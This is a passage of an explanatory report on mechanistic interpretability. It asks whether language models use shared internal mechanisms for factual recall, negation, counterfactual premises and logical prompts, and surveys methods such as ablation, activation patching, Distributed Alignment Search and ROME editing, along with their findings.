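# Do factual recall, negation, counterfactual premises and logic share internal mechanisms in language models?

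## What are the four kinds of prompt, and how can their mechanisms be compared?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training leaves many facts in the network's weights (its adjustable numbers). These stored facts let a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" although the prompt doesn't mention Paris. Prompts can also negate a stored fact, contradict it with a premise, or use it in an argument. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour, and how. One of its open questions is whether plain recall and these three variations use the same parts.

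The answer matters to anyone who wants to inspect or repair a model. Suppose a researcher finds the parts of a model that produce "Paris" and edits them to produce "Lyon". Whether the model then rules out Lyon instead of Paris when the sentence contains "not" depends on whether negation uses the edited parts. Most experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. These are mostly much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and a finding in one model may not hold in another.

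### Four prompts about one tower

| Kind of prompt | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris |
| Negated prompt | The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of | any other city |
| Counterfactual premise | Suppose workers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The Eiffel Tower is now in the city of | Rome |
| Logical prompt | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Everything in Paris is in France. So the Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France |

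Factual recall needs a subject (the Eiffel Tower) and a relation (the city it stands in), and the model has to produce the attribute that fits both. It can do much of this by adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" contribute independently to the answer "Italy". Likewise, "Eiffel Tower" raises the scores of words related to Paris, and "city of" raises the scores of city names, so "Paris" gets a boost from both.

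Addition fails for the negated prompt because "not" can go in front of any concept, so by itself it doesn't indicate the right answer. The model has to combine it with whatever it negates. The original answer, "Paris", is now wrong, and Rome, Lima and Tokyo are all right.

Given the counterfactual premise that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model could answer Paris, from its weights, or Rome, from the prompt, and it should answer Rome. It could do this by representing a world in which the tower stands in Rome, or by just copying the last city in the prompt.

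The correct answer to the logical prompt follows from the form of its premises, whatever their content. If everything in Blick is in Dorn and the tower is in Blick, then the tower is in Dorn, and a reader can work this out without having heard of either place. The version in the table is a poor test because a model could ignore the premises and still answer "France" from a stored fact about the Eiffel Tower. Prompts need to be designed so that a model can't get the answer through such shortcuts.

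### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching these ideas to non-experts. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it. The running vector at one token position is called the residual stream.

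Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position can read from that position and earlier ones, but not from later ones. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. In this report, a component is an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron. A circuit is a set of components that researchers claim is both sufficient and necessary for a task.

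Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the negated prompt, "not" comes after "Tower", so the vectors at "Tower" are identical to those in the plain prompt at every layer. This match follows from the architecture and doesn't show whether later steps use those vectors in the same way. A premise about Rome comes before the final mention of the tower, so it can change the vectors there.

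Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum:

h = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

Here E is the token's starting vector, Aᵢ and Mᵢ are what attention and the MLP add in layer i, and L is the number of layers. The last step, the unembedding, multiplies the final vector by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities.

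Experimenters seldom look at one logit alone. They use the logit difference between two answers, which for a prompt P is

Δ(P; Paris, Rome) = logit of "Paris" − logit of "Rome".

The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to this difference. Suppose the difference is 5 on the plain prompt and 2 on the negated one (invented numbers). Then "Paris" is about 148 times as likely as "Rome" on the plain prompt and about 7 times as likely on the negated one. The model still gives the wrong answer to the negated prompt, but "not" has had an effect that a count of right and wrong answers would not show.

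### Methods that read activations

An activation is any value the network computes while producing an answer, such as the residual stream at one layer and position. The simplest way to study activations is to record them without changing the model's computation.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents "not", researchers collect activation vectors from many plain and negated prompts, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. Zhou and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, at the position of the word or phrase that "not" negates, and by layer 4 the classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart almost perfectly. But when they disabled attention at the last position of the prompt, the damage came from disabling it around layer 14. The probe showed where the information was present but could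 not show where the model used it to choose an answer.

Information can be easy to decode from a model's activations but hard to use to steer the model. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B short texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in, say, a painting. Probes recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then tried to switch the model from one colour to the other by adding the average difference between the two kinds of activation to the residual stream. This worked 48% of the time, but twenty random directions of the same size worked between 16% and 58% of the time, so the calculated direction had no special effect.

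The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector, as though the model had to answer at that layer, and gives a ranking of tokens. The method is popular because the ranking is often readable, but the ranking is only approximate. Later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the information they use may not appear as a high-ranking token. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 vector at "Tower". When they copied that vector into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model answered "Paris".

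### Ablation

Experimenters use ablation to disable a component and see which behaviour suffers. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Resample ablation uses the component's output from another prompt.

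Other variants restrict which positions a head can attend to. Attention knockout blocks chosen positions, such as that of "not". Zhou and colleagues use a stricter version called attention sinking, which lets a head attend only to the first token of the text and the current token, so it can't bring in information from anywhere else. Inactive heads tend to attend mostly to the first token anyway. Zhou and colleagues think the intervention disturbs the model less than it might seem to, because these two positions already received between 64% and 80% of the last token's attention in the six models they measured, all with around 7 billion parameters.

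A common concern with ablation is that removing a part can put the network into a state that never occurred in training. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the resulting pattern of errors as a stress test of the model rather than a record of what the part normally does. Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is, because some models contain backup heads that do little until the head that normally does the job is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of an important head's lost contribution.

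### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces one activation with another instead of destroying it. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and replaces one of its activations with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information about which landmark the prompt was about. The experimenter repeats this across layers, positions and components.

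The choice of prompt pair determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list three partners for "The Colosseum is in". A prompt about the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark. The same sentence in Italian locates those that register the language. Swapping "the city of" for "the country of" locates those that select which attribute to recall. Patching cannot detect components that do identical work in both prompts, so patching between the plain and negated sentences about the tower shows what "not" changes but misses what the two sentences share. Finding shared components requires patching between landmarks within plain prompts, doing the same within negated prompts, and comparing the results.

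The direction of copying also affects the result. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary. The two methods can identify different components. Suppose a component suppresses "Paris" only when it receives both a signal for "not" from component A and the name of the city from component B. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour because B still carries the wrong input, so the experimenter may wrongly rule A out. If A and B instead carry the same signal and either is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour but noising only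 one doesn't break it, so only denoising finds them.

Ordinary patching also changes everything downstream of the patch, while path patching lets the change reach only one chosen receiver. Path patching can therefore show whether component A affects the answer through component B, or affects it directly while B only amplifies or dampens the result. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these two cases.

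### Distributed Alignment Search

A whole activation holds many things at once, and often only a small part of it matters to the task. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for that part. With the model's weights frozen, it learns a matrix R whose k columns span a small subspace of the activation. The intervention replaces what the target activation t holds inside that subspace with what the source activation s holds there:

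t′ = t + RRᵀ(s − t)

Everything outside the subspace stays the same. Training adjusts R until this swap changes the output as the experimenter specified, for example from the real colour to the painted one.

DAS searches for a subspace that works, so success alone proves little. Steele and colleagues repeat a warning by Sutter and others that any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on the kind of mapping allowed. DAS reduces this problem by allowing only linear subspaces, and comparing the results with random subspaces helps more. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a random one-dimensional subspace changed the colour in 58% of the test items, compared with 88% for a learned one-dimensional subspace and 100% for a learned four-dimensional one. Only the improvement over 58% counts as evidence. A stronger check is to train R on one task and apply it unchanged to another, because R was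 not trained to succeed on the second task.

### Three meanings of "shared"

When researchers say that two tasks share a mechanism, they may mean that both need the same components, that the model encodes something in the same direction or subspace of its activations for both, or that it follows the same procedure in both, possibly using different components. Experiments can support one of these claims and undermine another.

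In a small imaginary model, a late attention head, H, reads the position of the last "Tower" and copies whatever city it finds in one particular subspace to the end of the prompt. On the plain prompt, early MLPs have put Paris in that subspace. On the prompt with the premise, an attention head has copied Rome there from the previous sentence. The two tasks share a component, since ablating H ruins both, and a subspace, since a DAS subspace trained on plain prompts would also control the answer after a premise. But their procedures differ, because the model looks up Paris in its weights and copies Rome from the text.

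Suppose the model also has a second late head, K, which does for prompts with a premise exactly what H does for plain ones. Both tasks still use the same subspace, and the final copying step works the same way, but ablating H now damages only recall. A researcher who relied on ablation would therefore report two mechanisms, while one who relied on DAS would report a single shared mechanism.

In real models, two kinds of prompt can share one part of a mechanism but not another. In the experiment with the two colours, a single learned subspace controlled whether the model output the real colour or the painted one, but different heads wrote the two colours to the output. Steele and colleagues found an overlap of 0 out of 8 between the two sets of heads in Qwen2.5-3B and in two models from other families, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

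Common components can also make two mechanisms look more alike than they are. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of attention heads whose removal produces a chosen type of language impairment. The sets found on two tasks had heads in common, but a set that produced the intended impairment on one task rarely did so on the other. Some overlap is expected by chance, so any count of common heads needs to be compared with that baseline.

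### Single and double dissociations

If an ablation ruins negation but leaves factual recall intact, it doesn't follow that the ablated components are specific to negation. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, give the example of people who can walk normally but can hardly run. Running uses the same legs and lungs as walking but puts more strain on them. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact when they interpret the effects of brain injuries. Negated prompts are harder than plain ones for most models, so almost any damage might impair performance on them first.

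The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy in 1955, which *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes in detail. Researchers look for two injuries at different sites, one that impairs task II but spares task I, and another that impairs task I but spares task II. Running and throwing pass this test because a broken leg stops people running but not throwing, and a broken arm does the reverse. Walking and running fail it, since presumably nobody can run but not walk.

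*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, by Schmidt and Biafora, contains a short proof that the double pattern cannot be explained by a single quantity p that drives both tasks, if neither score falls as p rises. If recall is worse after ablation X than after ablation Y, then p must be lower after X. But if negation is better after X than after Y, then p must be higher after X, which is a contradiction.

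The comparison has to run between the two ablations, task by task. Davies, drawing on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, shows that it is not enough for each injury to leave a different task on top. These invented accuracies illustrate the trap:

| | Recall | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage to a single system | 95% | 70% |
| Heavy damage to the same system | 20% | 40% |
| Ablation X | 95% | 40% |
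| Ablation Y | 40% | 90% |

In the top two rows, the model does better on recall than on negation after light damage, and better on negation than on recall after heavy damage. One system could produce this pattern, even though it resembles a double dissociation, if recall withstands a little damage and then collapses, since the heavier damage is worse for both tasks. One system with a single resource cannot produce the pattern in the bottom two rows, where the model does better on recall after ablation X than after Y, but better on negation after Y than after X.

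Even so, the case for separate mechanisms is still an inference to the best explanation. Davies describes a system of two modules in which both tasks use both modules, but recall depends more on one and negation on the other. Partial damage to each module in turn would produce the crossed pattern. Chater and Ganis describe an electronic circuit of seven logic gates that stores one bit and can either repeat its input or hold on to an earlier one. They damaged it in every way they could and found that 5 lesions destroyed only repeating, 9 only holding and 16 both. Someone who saw only these counts would infer that the circuit had a repeating module and a holding module, but it has neither. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can also emerge in distributed networks with no clearly separable parts, and a transformer may well be such a network.

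The proof assumes that more of the underlying quantity never makes a task worse, and negation can violate that assumption. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* discusses a related point from Dunn and Kirsner, that a double dissociation no longer counts against a single process if nobody knows whether one of the two measures rises or falls with the underlying quantity. Recalling "Paris" more strongly helps a model on the plain prompt but hurts it on the negated one, where "Paris" is the wrong answer. Ablating a component that supplies "Paris" would then harm recall but not negation, and ablating one that suppresses "Paris" would harm negation but not recall. This would be a double dissociation even though both effects depend on one quantity, the strength of recall. This is a realistic possibility because Zhou and colleagues improved six models' accuracy on negated prompts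 by disabling some of their attention layers. Experiments that compare recall with negation therefore need to show more than a pair of opposite effects, for instance by tracing which components pass information to which.

Steele and colleagues report a double dissociation for a task closer to logic. The prompt gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a subspace trained on the reported colour changed the reported colour in every case and the recipient in none. Swapping a subspace trained on the recipient changed the recipient in every case and the colour in 32%. The separation was only partial in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Pythia-2.8b could not apply the rule, so it could not be used to test the separation. Each figure comes from a single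 training run of DAS. Because the prompt supplied the colours, the experiment separates reporting a given value from reasoning with it but does not test recall of stored facts.

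## How does a language model recall a fact?

The standard account of factual recall comes from studies of older open models, chiefly GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In this account, a model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" in three steps. Early MLPs add facts about the tower to the residual stream at "Tower", the last token of the subject. Information about the relation, "is in the city of", reaches the last token of the prompt, "of". Attention heads in later layers then read from "Tower" and write "Paris" at "of". Newer work supports parts of this account and disputes others.

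### Enriching the subject

"Tower" is the first position from which attention can reach the whole name. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found its importance with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, three times on each prompt. The first run was normal, and they saved its activations. In the second, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually made the model lose the answer. The third run kept the noise but restored one saved activation. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it wins back:

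indirect effect = P(Paris, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Paris, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers were also influential, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from them.

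To test whether the MLPs were responsible for this effect, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one from a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Apparently the MLPs turn the subject's name into information the model can use to recall the fact, and they have already done so by the higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern.

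Causal tracing shows that the vector at "Tower" matters, but it doesn't show what the vector contains. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used the logit lens to examine the contents of such vectors. For each subject, they took the 50 top-ranked tokens at each layer and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the share was close to 50% at the last subject token, well above the other positions they checked. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The average of the subject's starting vectors scored only 4% in GPT-2 XL, so most of this information comes from later computation.

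To find where the related tokens come from, researchers set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time. Doing this in the early layers cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

The relation comes later in the prompt, so the vector at "Tower" has to be useful for answering any question that might follow, whether about the tower's city, country or builder.

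### Bringing in the relation and extracting the answer

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find when information moves from "Tower" to "of". They stopped the last token from attending to either the subject or the rest of the prompt in chosen layers, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model had completed correctly. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer can still reach the last token through the next.

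Blocking the subject tokens cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So information about the relation arrives before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues propose that the last token then uses the relation as a query to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject representation. As evidence, they applied the logit lens to what each attention layer added at the last token. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer was the top token for at least one attention layer. This fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other tokens. The answer was the top token for an MLP layer in only 31.3% of prompts.

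The heads do more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject's vector. In the successful cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th in that vector on average, and the attention layer moved it to first place. Some of the knowledge needed for this seems to be stored in the heads themselves, not only in the MLPs. In 30.2% of the successful cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the subject to the answer.

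### Adding up the contributions

In almost a third of prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer even though no attention layer had that answer as its top token. This may be because several components each contribute a little. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) tested this idea on 106 prompts about ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b.

They used direct logit attribution, which applies the unembedding to each component's output separately. The final vector h is a sum, so the logit of "Paris" is one too:

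logit(Paris) = u·h = u·E + (u·A₁ + u·M₁) + … + (u·A_L + u·M_L)

Here u is the part of the unembedding that scores "Paris". The model rescales h before this step, but within a single run we can treat the rescaling as a common factor. Each attention output is the sum of the outputs of its heads, and each head's output is the sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. This let Chughtai and colleagues measure how much a head adds to the score for "Paris" by attending to "Tower" and how much by attending to "city of".

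They found three kinds of attention head. Subject heads draw at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They increase the scores of the subject's attributes, sometimes including irrelevant ones. For example, one increases the score of "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and increase the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both. Unlike early MLPs at the subject, MLPs at the last token act much like relation heads.

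Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding components that work against the answer. Removing the direct contribution of any one group increased the loss, a penalty for giving the right token a low probability, but by very different amounts. Removing the relation heads' contribution increased it by 710% for "is in the country of" but only 11% for "has the primary macronutrient of".

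A small example with invented logits shows how two incomplete contributions can produce the right answer:

| Source of the contribution | Paris | France | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel Tower" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "city of" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Paris ties with France on the subject alone and with Rome on the relation alone, with a probability just under 50% in each case if these are the only three tokens. Adding the two rows raises its probability to about 94%. In real models, the losing candidates can still rank high. When Chughtai and colleagues prompted Pythia-2.8b for the country of the Eiffel Tower, it ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

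Every transformer's logits are a sum. Under the additive account, the terms in that sum are also largely independent, so the row for "city of" stays the same whichever landmark the prompt mentions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a query, in which the relation determines what the heads take from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues did find a handful of heads that attend to the subject more when the relation calls for their kind of attribute, but all of them dealt with countries.

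The mechanisms in the table's two rows may also be less independent in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often produced the right answer while attending only to the relation tokens. For example, one head gave "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Information about the subject had presumably already moved to the relation tokens, so these heads would be using both the subject and the relation. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

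### Why "not" does not fit the sum

If "not" worked like "city of", it would add its own fixed row to the table. Zhou and colleagues point out that "not" by itself favours no particular answer, and the invented numbers illustrate why a fixed row cannot solve the problem.

Suppose the Colosseum's row is the mirror image of the tower's, with 4 for Rome and 0 for Paris. The plain prompt about the Colosseum then gives 7 for Rome and 3 for Paris. Let n(Paris) and n(Rome) be what "not" adds to the two cities. On the negated prompt about the tower, Rome should beat Paris, and on the one about the Colosseum, Paris should beat Rome:

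- Tower: 3 + n(Rome) > 7 + n(Paris), so n(Rome) − n(Paris) > 4
- Colosseum: 3 + n(Paris) > 7 + n(Rome), so n(Paris) − n(Rome) > 4

No pair of numbers satisfies both. A model could get around this if "not" added a large bonus to a third city, such as Lima. The model would then answer both prompts correctly, but it would be wrong when asked about a building in Lima.

The contribution of "not" has to depend on what it negates. For instance, if "not" reversed the sign of the subject's row, Paris would drop to −1 on the prompt about the tower and Rome would stay at 3, and the same rule would work for the Colosseum. Transformers can compute such interactions because "not" can change where a head attends or which MLP neurons become active. But a list of independent contributions to plain recall won't show these interactions.

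### Recall in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. Causal tracing again pointed to early MLPs at the last subject token in the GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at that token also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that the Qwen and Qwen-based models store facts largely in early attention layers.

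Their own severing test, modelled on the freezing experiment of Meng and colleagues, does not support this. They froze the layers in which the causal effect was most concentrated and measured how much of that effect disappeared:

| Model | Effect lost by freezing attention | Effect lost by freezing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
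| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this measure, MLPs dominate in all four. But Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a frozen attention layer, so they set attention outputs at the last subject token to zero across five layers at once. In most Qwen models, this sharply reduced the share of subject-related words among the model's top 50 output tokens. The results did not strictly follow model family, since Llama-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in this test and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results.

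Removing early attention could ruin recall even if the MLPs stored all the facts. At "Tower", only attention can bring in "Eiffel", and an MLP can hardly look up the Eiffel Tower before the two words are combined. A large effect of early attention therefore would not show that attention stores the facts. Choe and colleagues list architecture and the way models split subjects into tokens as possible causes of the difference, but leave the question open.

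Evidence on the later steps comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026), which examined Gemma 3, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", Yoon and colleagues found heads that attend to "Spain" and support the answer "Madrid", and others that attend to "the capital of" and support many answers of the right type. These look much like subject heads and relation heads. But the study selected the heads whose attention changed most under negation, so its results don't show how much ordinary recall depends on these heads.

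### Locating a fact and editing it

If recall depends on certain MLPs, changing their weights ought to change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method on this idea, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k* is a vector that identifies the subject, and the value v* is an output chosen to make the model give a new answer, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. ROME replaces W with

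Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises which keys occur together in ordinary text, and Λ is set so that Ŵk* = v*. The edit disturbs the layer's other memories as little as possible.

After an edit, GPT-2 XL rated the new answer more likely than the old one on 96% of reworded prompts and kept the right answer for 75% of similar subjects. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18. Causal tracing had found the largest average effects close to that layer. Meng and colleagues took these results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

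In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact with a strong causal tracing effect at a given layer is easier to edit there. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The pattern held for other editing methods and for GPT-2 XL. Even in a task designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

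The two findings are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. ROME achieved on average at least 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. If so, tracing still shows which activations carry a fact during recall, but not the best place to change it.

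This also casts doubt on Choe and colleagues' advice, based on tracing results, to edit attention rather than MLPs in Qwen models. Hase and colleagues tested neither Qwen models nor edits to attention, so the advice may be right, but it needs support from an editing experiment.

Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The additive account fits this well, since the attention heads it describes extract attributes from a subject and would not be expected to work in reverse.

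### Where another operation could act

Negation, a counterfactual premise or a logical argument could each leave most of this pathway alone and change it at one point.

One such point is the subject's vector, which an earlier premise can change but a later "not" cannot. To test whether the premise acts there, one could copy the vector at "Tower" from the prompt with the premise into a prompt without it. If the answer moves towards Rome, the premise has changed the subject's vector.

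An operation such as negation could instead change the information that comes from the relation. The phrase "is not in the city of" is still completed by a city, but the vectors at "the city of" can now indicate that the usual city is wrong. Yoon and colleagues traced much of the effect of negation through tokens like these.

During extraction, heads could attend less to "Tower" or attend to something else in the prompt, such as a city named in a premise. The subject's vector might still contain Paris, so a probe at "Tower" would show nothing unusual. For a logical prompt about invented places, the model would have to get the answer from some other source, since it has no stored facts about them.

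Finally, late heads and MLPs could raise or lower the scores of candidate answers after extraction. The logit lens at the last token might then show the score for "Paris" rising through the middle layers and falling near the end. In that case, the model would have recalled the fact in the ordinary way and then suppressed it.

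## Is negation a separate operation or a change to factual recall?

A model could handle a negated prompt by recalling "Paris" as usual and then lowering its score, or by working out which answers are still possible and raising their scores. Zhou and colleagues call these hypotheses suppression and construction, and define them for prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is". Under suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which combines with "animal" to raise the scores of answers such as "dog".

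### What would tell the two hypotheses apart

Many experiments measure only whether a model prefers a correct answer to the original one. That can't separate the hypotheses, as these invented scores for "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of" show:

| | Paris | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Suppression: subtract 5 from Paris | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Construction: add 5 to every other city | 7 | 8 | 4 |

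Rome scores 1 higher than Paris in both of the lower rows. The hypotheses differ only in how the cities score relative to other kinds of words, such as "France". Under the construction hypothesis, the model answers "Rome". Under suppression alone, it answers "France", which isn't a city. A model that relies on suppression therefore also needs a mechanism that keeps the answer in the right category.

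### Models that register "not" but answer wrongly

Early studies suggested that language models largely fail to process negation. According to *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021), Kassner and Schütze found in 2019 that pretrained models of the time failed on negated factual statements. Others later found that some models of that generation did respond to negation when they had enough context. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of negated questions on which performance did not straightforwardly improve as models grew.

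Zhou and colleagues separated the question of whether a model responds to "not" from the question of whether it answers correctly. They wrote 162 questions in four templates each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a negation and the other usually has "indeed" in its place, as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". Each prompt has one designated right answer, such as "frog" for the plain prompt and "dog" for the negated one. A model is accurate on a prompt if it gives the right answer a higher logit than the other answer. It is sensitive to negation on a pair if "not" shifts the logit difference in the right direction, even if the wrong answer stays ahead:

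Δ(negated prompt; frog, dog) < Δ(plain prompt; frog, dog)

They tested six models, none of them trained to follow instructions. The last column shows the effect of an intervention on late attention, explained below.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
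| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models respond to "not" too consistently to be guessing, even though their accuracy is near 50%. Zhou and colleagues think they are biased towards the original answer. In support, they found that OLMo-2's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off, as if the model had first learned the bias and then only partly overcome it. The low accuracy depends little on the choice of "frog" and "dog" as the two answers. It was still only 53% to 64% when they averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers.

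### Shortcut attention heads

The bias seems to come from attention in the later layers. Zhou and colleagues applied attention sinking, which stops heads from bringing in information from most of the prompt, to every layer from a chosen layer onward. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, starting at layer 17 raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so the gains on new prompts may be smaller. They call the responsible heads "shortcut attention heads" because they promote words merely associated with the negated phrase, such as "frog" for "amphibian".

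Zhou and colleagues argue that these heads are largely different from the ones that perform ordinary recall, since sinking from the best layer hardly reduced accuracy on plain prompts. But accuracy is too coarse to settle this, because the late heads could produce the same result while carrying out ordinary factual recall on both plain and negated prompts. Suppose the original answer leads by 5 on the plain prompt and by 2 on the negated one, and the late heads contribute 3 to its lead on both. Without them, the original answer still leads by 2 on the plain prompt, so the model still answers correctly. On the negated prompt it now trails by 1, so the model switches from a wrong answer to a correct one.

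### The evidence for construction

Zhou and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process "not" when they do so correctly. In Llama, "not" reaches the negated phrase by layer 4, and attention matters most around layer 14. Sinking attention around layer 17 increased accuracy on negated prompts, but doing so in much later layers made little difference.

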